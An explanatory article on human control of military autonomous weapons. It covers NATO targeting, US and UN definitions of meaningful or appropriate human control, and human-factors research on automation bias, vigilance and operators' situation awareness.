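# Human control of military autonomous systems and the research on how operators use them

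## What does it mean for a human to control a weapon?

In military policy and the law of war, human control of weapons concerns the part that people must play in an attack when machines can find, track and strike targets. For decades, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and an Israeli drone, the Harpy, has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since brought similar abilities to small drones and to software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

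Governments broadly agree that people should stay in control of weapons. Since 2017 their delegates have discussed the matter in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that on 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a text that requires human judgment and control. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate said that each state should decide for itself what form the control takes.

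Human control of a weapon can take different forms. A general who approves a list of targets controls which targets may be attacked, while an operator who can call off a drone in flight can stop a particular attack. How well either of them exercises control depends partly on how they behave with the machine. This is the subject of human-machine interaction research, which covers how people understand, supervise, trust and override machines, and how interfaces and training affect how they do so.

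### One target in the targeting cycle

Armed forces follow a targeting cycle that runs from finding and identifying a target to approving, carrying out and assessing an attack. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the six phases of NATO's cycle, drawing on doctrine and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

Suppose the target is a warehouse where an enemy army keeps artillery shells. Before the cycle begins, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves broad sets of targets, including military storage sites. In the first phase, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns political aims into tasks, such as cutting off ammunition to the enemy's guns. In the second phase, which takes much longer, analysts study the enemy's supply system and work out how losing the warehouse would affect it. Staff then vet the target by checking that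 the intelligence is correct and the building holds shells. They also validate it by assessing whether an attack would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's aims and what it would risk for civilians. Advisers take the case to a board, where the commander approves the target, rejects it or suspends the decision, for example because there is too little intelligence.

In the third phase, planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their surroundings. In the fourth, the commander gives final approval and assigns the strike to a part of the force. That part plans and carries out the mission in the fifth phase, following a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the sixth, analysts judge what the strike achieved, and their findings go back to the start of the cycle.

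Machines can act at most of these points. Ekelhof reports that by 2018 planners in the third phase used separate programs to estimate a weapon's effects and its collateral damage. Newer tools appeared first in the intelligence branches, which do most of the work in the second phase and have more data than they can easily handle. In the fifth phase, a missile or drone may recognise the warehouse and steer itself there.

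People can intervene at just as many points, but each point involves different people with different knowledge. The analyst who vets the warehouse may discover that families now shelter in it. The commander can refuse to approve it as a target. The operator of an armed drone can abort the strike, but may have little information beyond an image of the roof.

Ekelhof argues that the debate focuses too much on the fifth phase, when the weapon is used, although people mostly select targets in the second. If she is right, an army could require a person to fire every weapon and still let software do much of the target selection. Her account fits planned attacks best. She excludes self-defence, because a crew with a missile coming at its ship has no time for boards and working groups. Attacks on targets of opportunity, which soldiers call dynamic targeting, also leave far less time than the warehouse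 did.

### Weapons in and out of the loop

The best-known categories of weapon come from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026. The categories depend on who selects the target. Many writers use looser terms, calling a person "in the loop" if the attack needs their decision and "on the loop" if they watch and can interrupt. The table matches the two sets of terms and adds decision-support systems, which are software and not weapons.

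| Category | Who selects the target | Loop term | Fielded example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator; once activated, the weapon attacks only the targets or target groups the operator selected | In the loop | Switchblade 600 |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | On the loop | Phalanx |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, without further human action after activation | Out of the loop | Harpy |
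| Decision-support system | Software recommends a target or action; a person accepts or rejects it | In the loop | Lavender |

The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before diving into its target. In earlier versions, an operator mostly flew it and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Phalanx, a ship's gun, can do everything by itself, from searching for a missile to checking that the missile has been destroyed. The Harpy finds and attacks radar emitters, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon decades ago, according to Just Security. Lavender is an Israeli system that produced target recommendations in Gaza. The Israeli military calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence, in a statement quoted by The Cove, the Australian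 Army's professional discussion forum.

The vocabularies match only roughly. The directive classes a "fire and forget" homing missile as semi-autonomous if procedures make it likely that the missile will encounter only the target the operator chose, even though nobody has to be in any loop after launch. It also treats operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, because the supervisor can stop an attack but does not have to start it.

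The limits of the "specific target group" that an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select are also unclear. The group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking what a person selected or have begun to select their own targets.

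The same hardware can also be an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on how people use it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to attack or abort. If so, users operate the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon but could operate it as an autonomous one by changing their procedure.

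The term "in the loop" is too coarse for studying operators. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* adapts a finer, five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and the first three levels all put a human in the loop. At the first, a person finds and selects the target. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects one target and a person must approve it. The person has to compare targets at the second level but can simply agree at the third. The remaining two levels are supervision with a veto and full autonomy.

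The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a decision-support system that only recommends targets appears to fall outside its categories, no matter how much it influences who is killed.

### Three standards for the human role

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate with papers it began circulating in 2013. The group wanted international law to require such control over each attack. Broadly, this means that people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack for it to be truly their decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini say the phrase caught on with governments because anyone can understand it, it spares delegates from having to define autonomy, and its "constructive ambiguity" lets states with different aims support it. The Cove reports that 42 states backed it in a joint statement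 in September 2025.

The same ambiguity is also the phrase's weakness, because its supporters disagree on when control must happen and how much is enough. On what Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach, commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this helps little if the weapon then searches for targets that nobody knew about during planning, especially among civilians. But a rule that a person must choose every target would prohibit using Phalanx as intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose targets by default, allow human supervision with a veto for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, and rule out full autonomy.

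The United States prefers the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Pentagon adopted in 2012, before Article 36 began its campaign, and kept when it reissued the directive in 2023. The standard sets no fixed point at which a person must act. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. The argument has some merit, since a crew under missile attack and a staff planning next week's strike cannot sensibly follow the same procedure. But the vagueness also means that outsiders cannot tell when the level has become too low. The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The Pentagon uses training and other requirements to address whether they actually exercise it.

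Britain's term is "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove traces it to *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, a Ministry of Defence policy paper that presents such involvement as the means to meaningful human control. The British approach thus combines the campaigners' aim with the flexibility of the American wording. It does not specify what kind of involvement each context requires, and "involvement" is the weakest noun of the three, since a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it.

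UN negotiators have been combining these elements for years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The version the group adopted nine months later has "control and human judgment". Greece's delegate accepted that phrase in a United Nations session but said they preferred the earlier wording. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice of term as less important than a clear ban, missing from the December draft, on weapons that lack such control.

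The hardest substantive disagreement is about timing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether a person could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If so, a commander who sets the limits and then stops monitoring the system may have done enough. Otherwise, someone has to keep watching, and the weapon's safety depends partly on that person's attention and judgment.

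### Limits before the attack, interaction during it

Delegates have made more progress on the practical means of control. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) credits a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross with identifying three such means.

One way for people to control a weapon is to limit the weapon itself, for instance by the type of target it can attack. Another is to limit where and when people use it. The December 2025 draft combined these two approaches, under which states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. The third way is for people to interact with the machine during use, which includes watching what it does, adjusting it and switching it off.

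Research on operators is most relevant to supervision, which works only if the supervisor notices the problem, understands it and acts in time. By contrast, a weapon that physically cannot attack anything except incoming missiles stays within that limit even if its operator is exhausted or asleep. People set such limits too, and need to understand the system to set them well, but they can do this in advance and ask colleagues to check.

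Interaction also has to compensate when the other two fall short. Plans rest on assumptions about the battlefield, and Puscas points out that an interface lets operators step in when those assumptions fail. The interface is whatever connects the operator to the system, such as screens, buttons and alarms. If the system is a drone hundreds of kilometres away, the interface may supply everything the operator sees. Puscas expects interfaces and training to become more complicated as weapons become more autonomous, and warns that operators may trust the systems too much or too little.

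Researchers call it automation bias when an operator relies on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. An operator has calibrated trust when their reliance on a system matches how reliable it is in the situation at hand. For example, they might depend heavily on a drone's target recognition over open desert but doubt it in a smoke-filled town, if it is less accurate there.

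### Approving an attack and controlling it

Any of the standards can lead to a rule that someone must approve each attack, which is formal control. Control is effective when that person understands what is at stake, has time to think and can refuse.

The Cove illustrates the gap with a scenario. At 2:47 in the morning, an Australian commander receives a recommendation to strike from an allied force's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. Allied analysts, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours piecing together the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks the lawyer one question and the allied intelligence staff another, then authorises the strike, which goes as planned.

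The commander has complete formal control here and is also free to refuse, which meets one condition of effective control. But the commander has very little time, and understanding is the weakest part, because the commander neither built nor reviewed the system and cannot fully audit it. The good result proves little about whether control was effective, since a commander who approved every recommendation unread would have had the same result that night.

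Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish meaningful from perfunctory control by the human's role. The person should act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decision. Someone who approves every attack may still help investigators identify who was responsible, but will not stop an unlawful attack.

Negotiators knew of this problem. A July 2024 draft extended the description of autonomous weapons to those that need "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed the sentence as a guard against loopholes. By December 2025, the draft no longer included that sentence and covered systems that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Under this wording, a state could argue that pressing an approval button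 once counts as intervention. Critics could not answer that argument from a written procedure, because they would need to know what the person pressing the button contributes, including how often he or she stops a bad strike.

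## Why do defence organisations give research on operators priority?

Defence organisations give four reasons for studying operators as well as improving sensors and software. First, the law of war holds people responsible for attacks. Second, poor interaction between people and machines has led to unintended attacks. Third, soldiers leave equipment unused if they distrust it and misuse it if they trust it too much. Fourth, allies and the public expect a human to be in control. These reasons differ in strength and justify different kinds of research.

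### Legal duties and the responsibility problem

The law of war sets three main duties for the people who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction allows them to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Proportionality and precaution depend on facts that can change within hours, for example when families take shelter in an ammunition warehouse.

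The law of armed conflict does not generally prohibit armed forces from delegating military functions to autonomous systems, according to the preface of *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO collection edited by Williams and Scharre. But a machine cannot be held accountable for its actions, so an AI handbook from the JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, makes human commanders responsible for legal compliance.

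Even when the commander is named as responsible, it can be unclear who is to blame for a mistake. Suppose a drone's recognition software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. The commander approved only a search area, the operator saw nothing unusual, and the programmer had never heard of the place. Each may have acted reasonably, so there may be nobody a court could fairly blame. Legal scholars call this a responsibility gap. Elands (2023), writing for the Dutch research organisation TNO, found no international consensus on how to deal with it. Research on operators is relevant because blame usually depends on what a person knew or should have known, and experiments can show what a trained operator can understand and predict.

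States have also said, in a UN guiding principle, that human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. The Asser Institute in The Hague quotes this principle in a report on decision-support systems.

The legal reason is sound, but it is not specific to operators. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. On this view, a trained and certified staff that plans a lawful attack has already exercised the judgment the launch requires. If so, researchers should study planners at least as closely as operators. The argument is weaker for long missions, because the duty of precaution continues after launch and the staff's plan may be out of date.

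### Attacks that nobody intended

Accidents give defence organisations a safety reason to prioritise research on operators. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defense secretary, linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire. Its sources include a study of the Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

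The Pentagon wrote this concern into the 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), quotes the relevant rules. Designers must minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or loss of control. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

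A human reviewer can make a machine safer by catching some of its errors, but only to the extent that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reviewed experiments in which people overseeing a decision aid were more likely to make an error if the aid had made it first. The committee concluded that people "cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators of AI recommendations".

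The same written procedure can lead to more wrong attacks when the reviewer relies heavily on the program. Suppose the program misidentifies one target in 20. If the reviewer overlooks one in ten of those mistakes, one recommendation in 200 leads to a wrong attack. If heavy reliance causes the reviewer to overlook half of them, the figure is one in 40.

It is much less clear how often poor interaction causes real attacks. An accident investigation can establish what went wrong on one day, but not how many similar days passed without harm. Deveraux proposes a formal database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation. A draft defence bill in the US Senate would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Both proposals suggest that the Pentagon lacks an adequate record of such events for autonomous weapons.

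### Too little trust and too much

In 2012, the Defense Science Board was chiefly worried that the armed forces used autonomy too little. Its task force found that functions such as automatic landing, route planning and returning to base after losing contact worked well but were underused, partly because commanders and operators did not trust the machines to work as intended in every situation.

Much of that distrust may have been reasonable. The task force itself reported that the Pentagon had rushed unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan without adequate training, and that autonomous functions had bypassed the formal test process. Troops often learned to use the systems in combat. An operator who doubts an untested machine has calibrated trust, so training meant to "build trust", as the task force recommended, could make this operator's judgment worse.

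Barnes and colleagues instead wanted interfaces that calibrate trust, since operators can trust a software agent too much as well as too little. An army that wants calibrated trust, rather than simply more use, should sometimes be pleased if soldiers accept fewer of the agent's recommendations.

This is also the only reason that would persuade a commander with no interest in law or ethics, since equipment that soldiers ignore or misuse wastes money. It helps explain why research on trust has support inside armed forces, but it does not guarantee that the research will protect civilians.

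### What allies and publics expect

Barnes and colleagues predicted that the public would at first be far less forgiving when a computer error caused deaths than when a person made the same mistake. In a later study, reported by C4ISRNET (2016), the Defense Science Board also expected scepticism and resistance towards autonomous weapons.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a broader survey of public attitudes. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, the use rated least appropriate was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support fell most sharply when a use involved lethal force and no human.

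Yet Britain was the only country surveyed where average support for this system fell below the middle of the seven-point scale, at 3.89. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle supported the system less, but this principle made almost no difference to their view of military AI as a whole. Jungherr and colleagues expect the principle would have predicted answers more strongly if the question had described an offensive weapon. Their sample left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel. On this evidence, people prefer human control, but in most of the countries surveyed they would not, on average, reject a defensive weapon that lacks it.

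A NATO research group found that allies widely support meaningful human control but differ on what it involves in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector, a trade publication. These differences become a problem when one ally acts on another's targeting data, as in the Australian commander's ninety-second decision. The commander needs to know what the other ally's analysts checked.

Outside expectations are the weakest of the four reasons for doing research. They motivate a government to show that a person is present, and nominal approval may be enough for that. The legal and safety reasons require the government to find out whether the person affects the outcome.

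### How operators became a research subject

The Pentagon had asked the Defense Science Board's task force to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively". The task force considered operators because they were one of the obstacles to doing so, not because it had set out to protect human judgment.

The task force advised the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy", because the rankings focused on the computer rather than its collaboration with people, and a system could be at several levels at once. It said designers should instead state which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, in each phase of a mission and at each level of command. They should also be open about trade-offs, such as when a system tuned to expected situations gives more precise results but is more likely to fail when something unexpected happens. Investigators may then blame the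 failure on "human error". The task force asked researchers to work on natural interfaces and trusted collaboration, awareness of complex battlefields, large teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and methods of testing autonomy.

The Army Research Laboratory turned some of this into experiments. Barnes and colleagues listed five subjects: controlling several systems through software agents, transparency and appropriate trust, agent design, two-way communication, and more natural interfaces. All five involved what they called the "conundrum of control". An autonomous agent directs its own actions, yet the Army insisted that a human keep ultimate control. In a fast-changing fight there may be no time for the human to approve each action, and one person can supervise only a limited number of machines. Researchers had measured how long an operator could safely neglect a robot, but combat is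 too unpredictable for such figures to help.

One answer, tested in a series of simulations called RoboLeader, was to have a software agent supervise several vehicles while an operator supervised the agent. In the convoy experiments, the agent proposed new routes after unexpected events, while the operator also watched for threats. Short written explanations of the agent's reasoning reduced operators' misuse of it, but superfluous information hurt their performance. Operators' gaming experience and spatial ability also affected the results, so the laboratory recommended training suited to the individual.

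By 2021, the US Air Force Research Laboratory was worried that there might not be enough research to design AI systems that people could work with effectively. It asked the National Academies to find the gaps. An eleven-member committee set 57 research objectives over 15 years, on subjects that included trust, bias, training and situational awareness. The committee warned that a human-AI team would outperform either part alone only if people could predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its advice and control it in time. It expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. That forecast may prove wrong, but the committee also expected people to keep having difficulty monitoring machines as the machines became more capable.

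In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)*, a concept note on how AI and robotics might evolve in conflict and how human-machine teams could bring military advantage. *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), a note for the ministry's project on future command, took up the narrower question of how people teamed with machines make decisions. In Australia, the Army's research centre published a paper on command in 2021 whose title, *From Tools to Teammates*, reflects the ambition of the period.

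NATO's researchers have worked most directly on control. In a 2019 NATO working group paper, which the National Academies summarise, Boardman and Butcher set five conditions for meaningful control. The person must be free to choose, be able to affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system will do in its surroundings. These conditions are useful because researchers can test each one separately. For example, an operator may have plenty of time but no idea what the weapon will do next.

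Another NATO group studied the subject for four years. Its report, released in January 2026 and covered in GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, treats control as part of a system of people, organisations and technology rather than a feature of the weapon. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a symposium paper that draws on the group's work, lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments as the usual reasons to involve people.

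The emphasis has thus widened since 2012, from getting soldiers to use autonomy to include establishing when they control it. The older aim persists in NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), which presents the results of a workshop at a NATO-accredited command centre and treats trust and training as ways to achieve "true teaming". NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* summarises a symposium whose participants called for robust metrics of human control, which implies that researchers did not yet have an adequate way to measure how much control an operator has.

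### Money, staff and test capacity

It is harder to establish whether research on operators has priority in spending as well as in research plans. The Defense Science Board's 2012 study has tables of the US budget for unmanned aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles, but none for research on the people who operate them. The vehicle programmes may fund some of that research, in which case outsiders cannot easily separate it from spending on hardware. The summary of the National Academies' study sorts the 57 objectives by how soon researchers should meet them, but does not estimate the cost or the number of researchers needed.

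The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Machine Teaming (HMT)* (2022) is a tender notice from its Future Capability Group. It is weak evidence that the ministry gives operator research priority, because a ministry can buy equipment for human-machine teams without learning much about the people in them.

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of equipment under realistic conditions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Yet the draft bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would give the office the added task of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

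Several of the bill's other requirements concern operators. Weapons would have to allow supervision, provide a way to intervene or stop them, and give controllers adequate data. Engineers can confirm that a weapon has a stop button, but only a trial with real crews will show whether they press it in time. The bill, which may not pass, also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

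The cut is only a proposal, and the test office is not a laboratory for research on operators. Service laboratories could expand their own work even if the office shrinks. Still, the plan would weaken the testing that shows designers whether their assumptions about operators hold in the field. The Pentagon had already skipped this stage before 2012 because of wartime urgency.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command gives a similar impression. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026 to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, and it should begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its approved mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange". The quoted mission does not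 mention operators or their judgment.

However, the memo sets a deadline of 4 December 2026 for instructing the services on career fields for robotics. Specialist careers could keep experienced operators in the job and give them proper training, which many of their predecessors in Iraq and Afghanistan lacked. The benefit depends largely on whether the services train these specialists to question what the machines do as well as to operate them.

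Research on operators seems to be a real priority in the laboratories, where researchers have pursued the same questions for more than a decade. That priority looks much less secure when the Pentagon decides how fast to field weapons and how thoroughly to test them. Participants in the NATO symposium similarly worried that human factors would become "the first victim of speed (again)".

### Tool or teammate?

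Many of these programmes are described as "human-machine teaming", a term for people and machines that depend on each other to complete a task. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence department, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) warn that the term is often misunderstood. Ladetto, who commissioned the study, adds that the term influences a growing number of research budgets. He writes that a team usually means people with a common goal and a sense of solidarity, and asks whether "interaction" or "use" would be a better word for work with a machine.

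The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects more strongly. According to the National Academies, he argues that designers cannot deliver the perfect teammate that the word implies, so users may be misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people remain in control. The word creates a further problem for weapons, because saying that a human-machine team chose a target does not identify who chose it.

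Deveraux's monograph gives an unintended example by treating rapid defence against missiles as "human-machine teaming rather than employing autonomous weapons". Under the Pentagon's directive, however, a missile-defence gun such as Phalanx counts as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Under the new label, the gun still selects targets but no longer belongs to the category that attracts scrutiny. Barnes and colleagues describe a missile defence that an operator can override until a critical moment, after which it acts automatically. "Teaming" describes that arrangement poorly because it omits the important fact, which is when the operator loses the power to decide.

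The National Academies' committee granted that such objections had merit but kept the word. It argued that a soldier may depend on a helmet or a map, but neither has to coordinate with the soldier, as an AI system with some independence does. The need for coordination grows as the system becomes more capable, and decades of research on human teams can help designers meet it. Teammates also need not be equals. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with search dogs and drones, and each contributed something different. The committee held that humans should have authority over the AI system for ethical and practical reasons.

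Tsamados (2024) argues that control is better understood as the product of collaboration among several agents than as supervision by humans alone. This may well describe how a modern headquarters works, but it is less helpful to someone investigating an unlawful attack, who has to establish what particular people knew and decided.

There is little evidence on how the word "teammate" affects operators. Recent work by the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson, described in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, suggests that the label may make people less willing to work with AI, whereas critics might expect it to encourage too much trust. Her work concerns civilian workplaces, and soldiers may react differently. Researchers were still arguing both sides in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in a cognitive engineering journal.

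The committee makes a good case for studying the person and the machine together, but authority can still be defined clearly. The Defense Science Board's older advice to allocate each task explicitly would remove most of the danger of confusion over who has it. Designers of a missile defence system, for example, would have to write down who may override the system, up to what second, and who is responsible for what it does after that.

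## How can an operator lose control while still in charge?

An operator can have full authority over a weapon and a working stop button, yet fail to notice when to press it. Psychologists and engineers have studied such failures since the Second World War, mostly in aircraft, power stations and air traffic control. Their vocabulary differs from that of military writers, who say that a person who approves each attack is "in the loop". In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley count anyone who only accepts or rejects a computer's actions as out of the loop, because that person no longer controls the process directly. By their definition, the Australian commander who had ninety seconds to approve a strike was out of the loop.

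According to Kaber and Endsley, people in this position can stop noticing changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of the situation and forget how to do the task by hand. These effects do more harm when the system fails than when it works normally, so an operator can seem competent for months before anyone notices a problem.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the basic problem in chemical plants and other industrial processes, long before today's AI. Engineers automate the work they can specify in advance and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to include the rare and confusing cases. Those cases demand more skill than routine ones, but operators kept up their skills by doing the routine work that is now automated. Bainbridge pointed out that even experienced operators may lose their skills after a long time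 spent only monitoring a process.

Operators also lose track of what is going on. Before automation, some plant operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Suppose an air-defence crew used to classify all forty aircraft on its screen by hand. New software classifies thirty-eight and passes the two doubtful ones to the crew. The crew has less work, but it now handles only the hardest cases, and it has not followed the other thirty-eight aircraft, whose routes might have shown what the two were doing.

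Plant managers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning as it happens. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. An officer who reviews a target that software has picked out of millions of phone records is in much the same position.

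Bainbridge wanted plants to respond automatically and reliably to failures that develop within seconds, rather than depend on people to step in. If engineers could not achieve this and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

Her paper is mostly argument, with little data of its own. Forty years later, Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) found that it had held up well, citing lost skills among pilots and poor training in how to use automation. One study it cites found 26 accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding or working with the automation. These accidents show that trained professionals with every reason to pay attention can lose control of an automated system. They do not prove that pilots were safer without automation, because the study's list cannot show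 how many other accidents automation prevented.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer jumped once a second, and the volunteers had to report when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened at long, irregular intervals. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each half-hour after that.

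Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This slightly overstates his results, since his volunteers still caught about three in four of the pointer's double jumps. But a crew that missed a quarter of a weapon's mistakes would be a poor safeguard, and those mistakes may be much harder to spot than a double jump.

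Watching a quiet screen is also hard work. *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) summarises experiments in which people who had to stay attentive became very tired and rated their workload as high, even when they had little to do. Moving operators from flying drones to monitoring them may therefore not make their job easier.

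In a 2013 experiment on boredom, the engineer Mary "Missy" Cummings and her colleagues had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average participants were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session but still did well, apparently because they were good at switching their attention back when the vehicles needed it. This result is encouraging for long search missions, where a problem will often still be there a minute later, but much less so for a weapon that can select and hit a target while the operator is looking away.

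Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that operators must notice quickly, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. She was sceptical of making operators keep a log to stay attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. An operator can likewise press "approve" without taking in what they are approving.

### Losing track of the situation

Even an attentive operator may not understand what they are seeing. Researchers use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. A drone operator might perceive three trucks, understand that they are carrying wounded soldiers, and predict that they will reach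 a village before the missile does. An operator who reaches only the first level sees the trucks on the screen but has no reason to stop the attack.

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the founding experiment. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The researchers varied the program's role from doing nothing to doing everything. In between, it gave advice, acted only with the participant's consent, or acted unless the participant objected. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

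Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Participants under full automation had still seen the information but were less able to say what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route compares the options and remembers why one is better, but has no need to do this when watching a program choose. Participants with more control kept more of their awareness.

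The two middle arrangements in this experiment resemble the approval and veto in proposals for controlling weapons. Both left participants with formal power over the decision, but that power alone did not make them think it through as they would have if they had made the decision themselves.

Later results from Kaber and Endsley complicate this picture. The researchers had thirty students eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, and divided the work between student and computer in ten different ways. At random moments, they gave the students full control for a minute. They also froze the simulation to ask the students what was happening. Students eliminated the most boxes when they decided what to do and the computer helped carry it out. They eliminated fewer when they and the computer both generated strategies, perhaps because they had to consider the computer's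 ideas as well as their own.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a fuller account of this work, reports that people recovered better from failures when they had helped carry out the task. However, their awareness was sometimes higher when the computer made more of the choices, perhaps because they had more time to look around. Awareness thus does not fall by a fixed amount with each step of automation, and designers cannot assume that a middle level will be safest. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the earlier evidence for middle levels as mixed.

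Slides presented to the National Academies in 2021 summarise a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments. In those experiments, people with more automation looked less at the process behind the machine's output and understood less of what the machine was doing when it failed. They then intervened too late, wrongly or not at all.

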